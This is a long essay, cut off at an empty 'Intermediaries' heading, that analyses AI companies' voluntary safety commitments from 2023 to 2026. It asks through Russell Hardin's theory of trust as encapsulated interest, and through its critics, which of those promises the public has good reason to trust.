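# When an AI developer's incentives justify trusting its safety commitments

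## What AI companies have promised, and what it means to trust a promise

A safety commitment is a company's public promise to do something, or not to do it, to protect people from harm by its products. AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have made a series of these promises since 2023, often at the urging of governments. They have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They have also promised to publish what they find and, in some cases, to hold back a model they cannot make safe. Most of these promises are voluntary, so no regulator fines a company merely for breaking one.

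The public therefore relies largely on the companies' own motives. The political theorist Russell Hardin held that we have grounds to trust others when they have their own reasons to take our interests seriously. On that view, whether to believe an AI developer depends on what it gains or loses by keeping its word, and that depends first on what it has promised.

### The main commitments

Seven companies made the first set of voluntary safety commitments in July 2023. The American privacy group EPIC listed them in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Biden administration secured the commitments and published the text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration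 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies agreed to "internal and external red-teaming" of new models, in which testers inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm. They also agreed to publish a report on every significant new release. The text doesn't require a company to act on a bad result, and it mentions no inspector or penalty. The companies meant the promises to last until regulation on the same issues replaced them.

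On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which went further than the previous set. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. If the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

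The rest of the text, which AGORA archives as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gives the companies considerable discretion. They define the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change their approach later if they explain the change in public. They need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to judge whether they are following their own frameworks. The text contains no penalty for a breach. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

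Some companies already had frameworks of this kind. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, for example. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, identified the parts that recur in them:

- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy and run
- limits on what users can get the model to do
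- conditions under which the company will halt its plans to release a model

A company's safety framework is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, the company will do Y first. A company might write that if a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, it will secure the weights and block such requests before release. The company chooses X and Y, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the document. Some American states now require large developers to publish a framework.

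In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after a meeting with Donald Trump. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, to submit to independent audits, and to have a board committee review progress. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that the government announced no means of enforcement.

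The companies' promises later gained deadlines. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reported that the companies must have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that all six had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Auditors would give the public a check that the earlier promises lacked, although each company would hire its own.

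The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security dates from 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Six states and ten companies signed on the first day, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign that day, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The declaration remained open to new signatories, and the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, includes Britain and Japan.

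Developers that signed the call promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. They also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. That promise could be demanding in a country with strict standards, but it requires little in a country with none. The commitment to support outside evaluation is weaker because it is qualified twice, by "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and by "as appropriate". The signatories agreed on no common risk limits and no penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call was too weak.

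Some promises are more general. The Ditchley Foundation announced the Dumfries House Principles on 4 December, after talks that King Charles III had convened (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). The principles include the aim of making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design". It would be hard to show whether a company had kept or broken such a broad promise.

### Publishing, testing and stopping

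Keeping a promise to publish is a relatively small burden for a company. Staff have to write the report, and critics, competitors and lawyers may use it. The companies have also kept the right to leave things out. Under the 2023 commitments, they need to publish tests of dangerous capabilities only as far as it is responsible to do so. The Seoul text has an exception for commercially sensitive information, and the Paris signatories agreed to publish "non-sensitive findings". Anyone can see whether a company has published a report, but few outsiders have the access needed to find out what is missing from it.

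Testing costs more, because it takes skilled people, computing power and time before a launch. Some of that spending pays for itself. The companies acknowledged in 2023 that thorough red-teaming is "essential for building successful products", and a developer whose model leaks customers' data or gives them absurd answers will lose business. The commercial case is weaker for testing whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon, because most of the victims would not be the company's customers. A company could also describe anything from a token test to a serious one as red-teaming.

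A promise to stop costs far more to keep than a promise to test a model or publish a safety report. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $500 million a month. Its safety report might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and a careful round of tests several million. A three-month delay would cost $1.5 billion in sales, and some customers would switch to a competitor for good. These figures are invented, but the order would probably be the same with more realistic ones.

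The companies' July 2023 commitments included no promise to halt. They made one in Seoul, and many of their own frameworks contain conditions for halting a release. The Paris signatories promised to have the means to shut a model down, but not to use them. Duball describes no promise to halt in the September 2026 accord.

Even the Seoul clause takes effect only after the company itself judges where the threshold lies, whether the model has crossed it, and whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer under pressure could set the threshold high or take an optimistic view of its safeguards, and then release the model without openly breaking its word. Anyone deciding how much to trust a promise to stop therefore needs to know who makes those judgments as well as what the promise is.

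### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

People use "trust" to mean several different things, one of which is reliance. To *rely* on someone or something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, whatever the reason. People rely on alarm clocks, and they may rely on a cashier to give the right change only because a camera points at the till.

To *trust* someone is to rely on them in a particular matter because of what you believe about their motives towards you. If you leave your spare key with a neighbour because you think she cares about staying on good terms with you, you are trusting her with the key, but you might not trust her to do your taxes. Similarly, a person could trust a developer to report its test results but doubt that it would ever delay a profitable model.

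*Trustworthiness* is whatever in a party's character or incentives makes it correct to trust them. It does not depend on other people's opinions of them. People trust a skilled con artist who is not trustworthy, and they may not yet trust an honest mechanic who has just moved to town.

A *voluntary commitment* is a promise whose breach carries no legal penalty of its own. If a restaurant announces that it will stop using plastic straws and then keeps handing them out, it has broken a voluntary commitment. If it also advertised itself as plastic-free, it might be in legal trouble for the advertising, but not for breaking the promise. Judging whether the restaurant will keep its promise therefore means looking at its other reasons to do so, such as the owner's convictions or the risk of annoying customers.

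*Self-regulation* means that a company or an industry writes its own rules and applies them to itself. Friends playing football in a park do something similar when they call their own fouls, and it works tolerably well when they all want another game next week. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an analysis for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the September 2026 accord as a voluntary path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing".

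An *externality* is a cost of a company's conduct that falls on people outside the company and does not appear in its accounts. For example, a bar that plays loud music until three in the morning makes money while keeping the people upstairs awake. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients would bear most of the damage, at least until a court made the developer pay for some of it. Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that the American people bear the costs of AI developers' unsafe decisions, and concludes that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

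A company that broke certain safety promises would bear much of the harm itself. In the 2023 commitments, the companies agreed to guard the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property. Theft would hurt the company as well as the public, so people can reasonably rely on a developer to try to protect the weights, whatever they think of its character. Hardin's theory addresses whether this reliance counts as trust or only reflects an overlap of interests.

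### Whether people trust, and whether they would be right to

Surveys of trust in AI companies measure respondents' attitudes, which can change while the companies' conduct stays the same. A good advertising campaign may raise trust in a careless developer, and a scandal at one firm may lower trust in a careful competitor. People can also trust a company that is deceiving them, as a con artist's clients do until their money disappears.

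Governments and companies often seek this first kind of trust. The Paris signatories want independent evaluation to "foster the necessary trust" and so help AI spread more widely. In 2023 the companies gave "ensuring public confidence" as one reason for red-teaming. Neither aim is objectionable, but if the public were easily reassured, a company could achieve both without becoming any safer.

Whether people would be right to trust an AI company's promise depends on what the company would gain and lose by keeping it, and on who would find out if the company broke it. People who trust a promise that the company has strong reasons to break may go without laws they need, while people who distrust one that it has strong reasons to keep may spend time and political effort enforcing something that would have happened anyway.

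After the White House meeting in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." If Huang is right, developers will keep their safety promises because it suits them to, and the lack of penalties hardly matters. If Pascal is right, developers' interests conflict with their promises, and they will break voluntary ones under pressure. Both views are too general, because promises differ greatly in how much they require a developer to give up. A developer may have excellent reasons to protect its weights but rather poor ones to shelve a finished model. The question is therefore which promises a developer's own interest gives the public good reason to trust, and under which conditions.

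## Trust as encapsulated interest

A café owner buys bread from a baker, who delivers it every morning. The baker wants to keep the order, so he gets up early and calls ahead if his van breaks down, even though he has no special fondness for the café. Under Hardin's theory in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the café owner has good grounds to trust the baker because the baker has his own reason to look after the café's interests. Hardin called this *encapsulated interest*, meaning that the baker's interests have come to include the café owner's.

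### Hardin's definition

In Hardin's first-person definition, I trust you because I believe it is "in your interest to take my interests in the relevant matter seriously". I believe this because you value "the continuation of our relationship", and so gain by paying attention to what I need. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces the passage from the first page of Hardin's book.

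The words "in the relevant matter" make trust a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. This form predates Hardin. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, find it implicit in the work of the philosopher H. J. N. Horsburgh around 1960. On this view, a survey question such as "Do you trust AI companies?" is incomplete until someone adds what the companies are trusted to do.

On this account, trust is also a judgement, not a choice. As Karen Jones, a philosopher who rejects much of Hardin's theory, explains in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, to trust B is to believe that B is trustworthy in the matter. The belief is true or false, and only evidence about B can justify it. She compares trusting for any other reason to Pascal's wager, in which a person tries to believe in God because believing would benefit them. People can still choose how to act. A patient who doubts the only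 surgeon in town may still have the operation, relying on him without trusting him. A government that accepts voluntary promises from AI developers because it has no law ready may be doing the same.

Jones wants to leave room for a more hopeful kind of trust. A parent might leave a rather unreliable teenager in charge of the house, expecting the responsibility to improve him. Hardin would say that the parent is acting as if she trusted her son. The difference matters for proposals to treat companies as responsible in order to make them responsible. That may be a sensible gamble, but on Hardin's view its supporters have to defend it as a gamble and can't cite trust as evidence that it will work.

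Because trust is a belief, it depends on what the truster knows. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, argued that people must judge others with the knowledge they happen to have, much of it from early experience. Two people can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same baker even if both reason well. Someone who has had many bad experiences may trust too little and miss dealings that would have benefited both sides.

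The remaining words concern B's motive. B must take A's interests *seriously* but need not put them first, so the baker may still be late on the morning of his daughter's wedding. Hardin (2004) says explicitly in *Internet Capital* that a trustworthy person may let the truster down, and claims only that he has a strong interest in not doing so. That interest must come from the relationship, so the baker would lose this reason to be reliable if the café closed or he were about to retire.

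The definition covers B's motives but not B's ability. A baker with a broken oven will fail the café however much he values its business. Hardin assumed competence as a further requirement. *The practice of trust* compares him with the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who list competence, integrity and benevolence as grounds for trust. Competence is easy to add to the definition, but the omission matters for any promise that requires difficult technical work.

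### Four hard cases

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each keeps to her own side because she doesn't want to die. Each relies on the other, with good reason. But on Hardin's definition neither trusts the other, because their interests only coincide and neither has made the other's interests part of her own. Hardin describes driving on the right as a convention that each person follows because it suits her. She would follow it even if she didn't care about oncoming drivers.

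Hardin is right to draw this line, though it sounds odd because people do talk about trusting other drivers. The difference appears when the interests stop coinciding. If one of the drivers is in a forty-tonne lorry, a collision would damage little more than his paintwork. His fear for his own life no longer protects the woman in the small car, so she needs him to care about something else, such as her safety or his licence.

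Hardin made the same point about the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could tell the time by his daily walk. As Faulkner (2017) explains in *The Problem of Trust*, they would have been trusting Kant only if he had set out partly for their sake. Reliance doesn't even require friendly interests. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) imagines a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave for work at nine, as she always does.

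An AI developer's promise to guard its model weights is largely a case of coinciding interests, so people can rely on it without trusting the company. But a company that considers only its own losses will spend only enough to protect itself, which may be less than the public needs. If a thief could do ten times as much damage to strangers as to the company, the company would have much less reason to prevent the theft than the public does.

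Hardin's swindler comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer secretly lends army funds to a merchant named Trifonov, and both men profit. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the borrowed money and denies that they ever had an arrangement.

On Hardin's account, the officer did trust Trifonov, and was right to until the end, since Trifonov wanted the next loan more than he wanted to keep the current one. The officer's mistake was to go on trusting him when there would be no next loan. Jones thinks Trifonov was never trustworthy. He kept track of the officer's expectations and met them only while doing so was profitable, and the officer's dependence on him was never in itself a reason for him to act.

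Hardin's verdict is useful for predicting what Trifonov would do, since anyone who knew what he wanted could have said in advance which loan he would keep. Jones describes the man better. They disagree partly about whether "trustworthy" describes a person's character or their situation, and Hardin's theory is mostly about situations.

The case gets worse if both men know which loan will be the last. Trifonov will keep that one, so the officer won't make it. The loan before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier loan, back to the first. Faulkner notes that this unravelling threatens any relationship with a foreseeable end. An arrangement like Trifonov's can last only while nobody knows when it will end, or while the lender hasn't followed this reasoning.

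Trifonov took the officer's interests seriously for years while the two of them robbed the army, which owned the money. Encapsulated interest protects only the person inside the relationship, so a developer could be thoroughly trustworthy towards its investors, or towards the firms that pay for its models, and still endanger everyone else.

Hardin's third example is a machine that serves its owner. In a passage that Hatherley quotes, Hardin wrote, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton." This held even for one built to find out what he wanted and provide it, although he thought he might rely on it heavily. The automaton has no interests of its own, so it cannot encapsulate his.

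Hatherley applies the argument to AI systems that diagnose illness. He argues that patients can rely on an accurate system but can't trust it, because it has no motives towards them. If it missed a fatal illness, they would blame its designers, the doctor or the hospital. That seems right for diagnostic systems, but Hardin's account is harder to apply to AI agents that pursue goals over many days, because it's unclear whether such goals count as interests. This problem doesn't arise for a company's safety commitment, because the people who run the company make the promise and can be held to it, whatever their model is like.

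In the same passage, Hardin requires the trusted person to take the truster's interests into account "because they are mine". If that means concern for the truster as a person, Trifonov was never trustworthy and Jones is right. If it means only that the truster's interests must figure in the trusted person's plans, Hardin can keep his verdict on Trifonov. The rest of his theory fits this weaker reading, since the baker in a standing arrangement need not care about the café owner beyond the order.

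A debtor may repay a loan only because she fears the court. Her lender expects repayment because of what he believes about her motives. Hardin's definition still doesn't count this as trust, since she doesn't care whether she ever deals with him again. The lender is relying on the court. Hardin thought that large transactions generally need this kind of backing. He observed that few people would sell a house in return for a legally unenforceable promise of monthly payments over twenty years.

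Hardin also held that it is pointless to speak of trust when the other person is acting at gunpoint. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that Hardin's kind of trust still reduces to knowledge and power. Henry Farrell replies in *Trust, Distrust, and Power* (2004) that this oversimplifies, since a gunman has power over his victim and knows the victim's interests, yet no trust results.

Farrell is right about the gunman, but the line is less clear for the debtor. Suppose she fears the court and also hopes to borrow from the same lender next year. Hardin counts only the second of these reasons to pay. Yet the lender's refusal to lend again would be a penalty too. Excluding the court makes sense mainly because a different party does the enforcing, and because an observer would have to look elsewhere to see whether the enforcement still works.

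Enforcement can reduce the need for trust. James (2001), in *The Trust Paradox*, points out that the incentives that make someone safe to deal with also remove the vulnerability that made trust necessary. Nickel and Vaesen describe a client who hires a dredging company. The client could simply trust the firm, knowing that it has a reputation to protect and that regulators exist. If the client instead studies the firm's whole history, monitors each stage of the work and takes out insurance, it hardly needs to trust the firm at all. Outside audits of AI developers, if they worked, would similarly replace some of the public's trust with knowledge, and the public would be better off.

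### The rival accounts

Philosophers disagree widely about what trust is. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes theories that connect it variously to reliance, optimism, belief and obligation. Hardin's account is close to the tradition that treats trusting as a kind of bet on what someone will do, which Nickel and Vaesen trace to Thomas Hobbes. But Hardin also requires a particular motive, and his best-known critics think he has chosen the wrong one.

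Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), held that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill, rather than on habit, fear or any other motive they could have while wishing the truster harm. People who trust in this way can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Someone may be annoyed when her alarm clock fails, but she feels wronged when a friend reads her diary. Baier also noted that many trusting relationships, such as a small child's with a parent, look nothing like a contract or an exchange.

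Her objection applies to the baker. If he serves the café purely for the money, he could despise its owner, and if he dropped her for a better customer, that would show only that she had predicted his behaviour badly. But most people would expect her to feel somewhat betrayed, at least if he had given her his word, and Hardin's definition doesn't explain that feeling very well.

Jones objects, however, that Baier never defines goodwill. If goodwill means friendly feelings, it excludes a conscientious doctor who doesn't much like her patients. If it also covers honesty, integrity and conscientiousness, it means little more than "some good motive or other", and that motive might not concern the truster.

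Jones defended a goodwill account in 1996, but *From Trust to Trustworthiness* replaces goodwill with something more precise. B is trustworthy towards A in some area if B is competent in it and would treat the fact that A is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. A stronger reason can override this one, but not easily. Friendship and professional conscience can make someone respond in this way, but fear can't. Jones tests this by asking whether a frightened person would still care that someone is counting on her if there were no prospect of punishment. When she applies the same test to self-interest, Trifonov fails it.

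This is the most serious challenge to Hardin because it concerns how people will behave, not just how to use a word. Someone who responds to being counted on will sometimes keep a promise that a self-interested person would break. Still, anyone using the test needs to know what B would do if the incentives changed, and B usually has a strong reason to hide this.

Katherine Hawley's account of trust in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) leaves out motives. She argued that trusting people to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it, while distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Neither attitude fits when there is no commitment. For example, nobody distrusts a stranger for failing to mow their lawn, because the stranger never undertook to mow it. People can take on commitments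 through their jobs and roles as well as by promising.

Unlike Hardin's definition, Hawley's seems to count the lender as trusting the debtor, since he believes she has a commitment and relies on her to meet it. This is closer to ordinary speech, but Hawley's account helps less in deciding whether to lend, because it identifies what the debtor owes and leaves the lender to work out whether she will pay.

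The philosopher Onora O'Neill focused less on defining trust than on when people should trust. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and later work, she criticised the common demand to restore public trust in institutions, because trust in a crook is not worth restoring. She argued that people should aim to trust those who deserve it and withhold trust from those who don't, which requires evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in the matter in question. She also warned that publishing more information does little good if the people who receive it can't assess it.

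Giving the other party some power is often good evidence of trustworthiness. Hardin takes an example from John Mueller's history of the Philadelphia department store Wanamaker's. When nearly all sellers left buyers to look out for themselves, John Wanamaker advertised that his store would take back anything it sold for a full refund. A customer could see that selling a bad coat would cost Wanamaker money, so she didn't have to judge his character.

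Faulkner raises a different objection, about people who meet only once. Economists study such meetings with an experiment called the Trust Game. In his version, an investor has £100 and may send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies the sum by four, and the stranger decides how much to send back. If the investor sends everything and the stranger returns half, each ends up with £200. Over many rounds, the stranger has a reason to be fair, because otherwise the investor will stop sending money. If they play once and know nothing about each other, the stranger has no such reason, and Hardin's account gives the investor no ground for trust. Even so, people in experiments mostly cooperate, and they think the stranger ought to send something back.

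### Hardin's replies

Hardin accepted that some people honor others' trust for moral reasons, or because they want to be reliable people. In *Internet Capital* he calls both credible grounds for trust and says each probably applies to some relationships. He thought they were far less common than encapsulated interest, because we rarely know others well enough to be sure of their principles.

Hardin also argued against treating trustworthiness as a fixed trait. If it were one, whenever you trusted a man and I distrusted him, one of us would have to be mistaken, but we might both be right. The baker may be scrupulous with the café and careless with tourists he will never see again, and his interests explain the difference better than his character does. But the argument doesn't count against Jones's later account, in which a person can be trustworthy towards one person and not another.

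Hardin said that most rival theories of trust were really theories of trustworthiness. Goodwill may be what makes a friend reliable, but the person who trusts her simply believes that she is reliable. Jones agrees that the two ideas belong together, but uses the connection against Hardin. If trustworthiness requires more than a favourable balance of incentives, then someone who believes only in the incentives has judged the other party to be predictable rather than trustworthy.

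Hardin would concede most of Faulkner's objection. He held that trust as encapsulated interest could never govern all our dealings, because nobody can have continuing relationships with millions of strangers. Small communities also rely on shared norms, large societies use law, and people who need a plumber ask a neighbour or look for a certificate. This fairly describes how strangers cooperate, but it doesn't explain why players in the Trust Game share money when no law or neighbour makes them. Moral character is a more plausible explanation, which suggests that Hardin gave it too small a role.

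The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed a motive somewhere between interest and character. Nearly everyone wants others to think well of them, so openly relying on someone gives that person a reason to prove reliable. Faulkner answers that people usually have other interests too, and that a truster who knows nothing about those interests can't tell which will prevail. Hardin's treatment of reputation partly avoids this problem. He regarded a shop's reputation as a claim about its future interests rather than a record of its character. The shop will treat customers fairly because it has a valuable name to lose. A good record is evidence of this only as long as the name is worth more than the shop could gain by cheating.

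### Which disagreements matter for a company's promise

The dispute over the word "trust" matters little for predicting what a developer will do. If a developer withholds a dangerous model because releasing it would ruin the company, the public is as safe as if the directors had acted from conscience. Someone who agrees with Baier can say that people *rely on* the developer rather than trust it, and the prediction stays the same. Whether the public would be entitled to feel betrayed matters for blame, but it doesn't change the prediction either.

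Hardin and his critics agree that a purely self-interested party stops cooperating once it would gain more from a breach than the relationship is worth to it. A company might reach that point when it is close to bankruptcy, or when a new model could earn so much that its customers' future goodwill seems worth little by comparison. Like Trifonov's, its clean record from easier years would then be weak evidence that it will keep its commitments.

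Moral motives could also carry a company through such a moment. Some people who run AI companies, or work for them, probably do regard the public's dependence on them as a reason to be careful. But outsiders can't easily check this, and those people may leave or lose an argument with their investors. The best evidence would be a large sacrifice that the company's interests did not require. Jones thinks many people are "almost trustworthy", meaning they see that others depend on them but give more weight to competing concerns. She suggests that reducing their conflicts of interest may be enough to make them trustworthy. Changing a company's incentives can therefore help its conscientious staff as well as restrain the others.

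Hawley's account instead helps establish what a company has committed to do. On her view, the Seoul promise to halt gives people more to rely on than a general aim of making AI safe. Competence needs separate attention, because a developer may sincerely intend to catch every dangerous ability but not know how to test for some of them. O'Neill's demand for evidence applies to all of this.

One part of Hardin's definition is harder to apply to AI developers. The baker knows the café owner and doesn't want to lose her as a customer, but most of the people whom a dangerous AI model could harm have never bought anything from its developer. Hardin also doubted that ordinary people could trust governments and other large institutions in his sense at all. He wrote that "trust is not an issue" even in his dealings with shops, where he was a paying customer.

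## Whether the public can trust a company in this sense

Hardin developed his doubts about trusting large institutions mainly by writing about governments. Surveys had shown trust in political institutions falling steeply in the United States and less steeply in Western Europe, which worried many scholars. Hardin thought citizens might be right not to trust their governments. His reasons also apply to companies, though not all equally.

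### Hardin's argument about government

John Locke wrote that society hands power to its governors with an "express or tacit Trust" that they will use it for the people's good. Hardin's essay *Do we want trust in government?* (1999) distinguishes this idea from one he traces to Thomas Hobbes, that people can deal safely with one another because a government keeps order. Almost everyone except anarchists accepts Hobbes's idea, and Hardin argues against Locke's.

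Warren, in his *Introduction* to the book that contains the essay, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. I can trust you only if I know, or think I know, relevant things about you, especially your motives towards me.
2. The motive that counts is encapsulated interest, which requires a continuing relationship between us.
3. Typical citizens never meet most of the people who govern them, cannot observe what those people do, and have no personal dealings with them.
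4. Citizens who trust their government have therefore made a "mistaken inference".
5. Nobody should want people to hold a belief without grounds, so we should not generally want trust in government.

In the lecture *Government without Trust* (2011), Hardin allowed that someone might know an official or a small agency well enough to trust them, as a farmer might after dealing with the same inspector for twenty years. He also argued that other theories of trust wouldn't help, because they base trustworthiness on character, moral commitments or the wish to stay on good terms, and none of these can readily be applied to an institution.

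Hardin did not find this alarming. He cited surveys suggesting that perhaps five percent of people know enough to judge much of the government trustworthy. Since governments function anyway, he concluded that they don't need their citizens' trust. In an article with the same title, Hardin (2013) suggested that trust may be declining because governments do less, now that a globalised economy has largely escaped their control. If he was right, companies now hold some of the power that once made people ask whether they could trust governments.

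Möllering (2013) replied in *Comment on Hardin, 'Government without trust'* that trust in government may be overrated but that calling it impossible or unnecessary is an overstatement. He adds that a lack of knowledge can prompt trust as well as prevent it (quoted in Flaneur, *Is the public trust in government in terminal decline?*). Many people trust a surgeon or a pilot in this way. But this explains why people trust, and Hardin was asking whether they have good grounds to.

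Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, makes a stronger objection. He thinks Hardin describes only "predictive" trust, a belief about what someone will do. A citizen can also expect officials to do something because she is relying on them to do it. She can presume that they will, without working out anyone's interests, unless she has a particular reason to doubt it. Much of ordinary life depends on presumptions like this. But she may well have a particular reason to doubt a company's promise, namely that the company would earn a great deal by breaking it. Faulkner's presumption is therefore weakest for expensive promises, such as a promise to halt a model.

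The sociologist Claus Offe, whose essay Warren also summarises, agrees with Hardin that trusting an institution differs from trusting a neighbour, because an institution cannot return anyone's trust. But Offe thinks people can trust an institution in another sense if they know its basic rules and values and know that its members regard these as binding. Someone may trust a court she has never entered because she knows what judges ought to do and believes that most judges care about doing it. A developer's safety framework is much newer than the norms of a court, and the company can rewrite it. To trust the company in Offe's sense, outsiders would need evidence that its staff treat the framework as binding even when that means giving up a launch.

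### Customers and non-users

Some of a company's customers have the relationship that citizens lack. A bank that pays an AI developer $10 million a year probably has named contacts there. It can demand a security review before renewing its contract, or move to a competitor. The developer therefore has its own reason to protect the bank's data. A $20 subscriber has much less influence, since the developer wouldn't notice if she left. But the developer wants to keep millions of people like her, so it will look after the interests they share.

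These relationships cover only certain matters. The bank pays for accurate answers, privacy and a service that doesn't break down. It doesn't pay the developer to stop strangers from misusing the model, and it may dislike safeguards that slow its work or block its legitimate requests. A developer could therefore take good care of its customers and, partly for that reason, do less for everyone else.

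People who have never used the developer's products have no relationship with it. If a model helps a terrorist group make a virus and release it in a city, many of the people who fall ill will never have paid the developer anything, so they could not have withdrawn their business beforehand. Faulkner holds that trust has to involve willing reliance, but non-users rely on the developer because they have no alternative. Locke could at least say that society had put its governors in charge, but non-users never gave AI developers any power over them.

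Non-users' behaviour also reveals little about what they think of a developer. The political scientist Margaret Levi, who worked with Hardin, proposes in *A State of Trust* (1996) that people show trust when they enter a transaction and spend little effort on checking the other party or enforcing the bargain. By this measure, a bank that renews its contract without a review is trusting the developer. A non-user makes no transaction, so the measure can't detect trust in her case. She may never read a safety report, but out of lack of interest rather than confidence. Levi points out that people also stop checking when they feel certain that the other side will act against them.

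A developer still has some reasons to care about non-users. They may become customers, they vote for politicians who could regulate the industry, and they sit on juries. Existing customers may also care about them. A hospital, for example, wouldn't want its patients to learn that it buys software from a company that helped cause an epidemic. Apart from the hope of future sales, though, these reasons depend on lawmakers, courts or customers acting on the non-users' behalf.

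### Who keeps the promise

Suppose a founder promises that her company will delay any model that fails a certain test. She means it, and people who know her have good reason to believe her. Three years later a model fails, but the founder has left and her successor has promised investors a launch that spring. The researchers who ran the test want a delay but can't order one, and some of them own shares that will rise if the launch goes ahead. The directors could overrule the new chief executive, though the investors who appointed them would object.

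On Hardin's theory, the public would need to judge each of these people separately, because each has different interests. Good grounds for trusting the founder are not grounds for trusting her successor. Pay can divide interests further, as it does for bankers whose bonuses depend on this year's profits. Cook, Hardin and Levi's *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) lists management pay schemes among the devices that can make people cooperate without trusting each other. Such a scheme can bring managers' interests closer to shareholders', but it helps the public only if shareholders would also lose from harm to the public. Some AI developers have adopted company structures meant to tie managers to a wider mission as well.

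A defender of encapsulated interest could answer that a company's interests may stay much the same when its people change. The new chief executive inherits the company's name, customers, contracts and lawsuits, so a scandal that would have driven away half the customers under the founder would do the same under her successor. A company even has one advantage over a person, because it has no fixed retirement date and its managers are therefore less likely than Trifonov to know which deal will be the last. Even a manager who is about to leave has some reason to protect the company's future if she holds shares, since other people will buy them only if they expect the company to prosper.

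This answer is sound, but it fails if managers can collect their rewards and leave before the harm appears, or if the company is close to bankruptcy. It may also weaken if the company's business changes. A developer that sells mainly to households needs a good public reputation. If it later earned most of its money from a few military contracts, it would need that reputation less, even if the same people were still in charge.

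Hawley's account of trust as reliance on a commitment deals better with the founder's departure. If she made the promise on the company's behalf, the company is still committed after she leaves, and her successor can't excuse a breach by saying that he never promised anything. This makes it clear whom to blame, but it doesn't restore the founder's personal motive for keeping the promise, which may have been the main reason to believe it.

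### What outsiders can know

Outsiders can judge a company's motives more easily than a government's. Hardin's citizen faces hundreds or thousands of agencies and offices whose staff pursue many different aims, whereas a company that depends on investors must eventually make money or persuade them that it will. An outsider can often work out what the company stands to gain from a decision by looking at its prices, its rivals and the penalties it faces. This meets part of Hardin's demand for knowledge, though what the outsider learns may be a reason not to trust the company.

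A company's conduct is usually harder to see than a government's. Governments face elections, hearings and courts, and many have laws that require them to release documents. A company can keep its tests and internal arguments secret, such as an email in which a researcher warned a manager, and this secrecy makes punishment for deception less likely. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a later book from the research programme on trust to which Hardin and Levi belonged, offers the rule of thumb that deception is more likely where it brings large gains and little punishment.

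Sometimes the company itself doesn't know that its products harm people. An essay in TIME argues that technology companies are not very good at recognising such harm, or at finding remedies that would leave their business model intact. Even if the public knew the managers' motives perfectly, it could not detect such a mistake from them.

### Intermediaries

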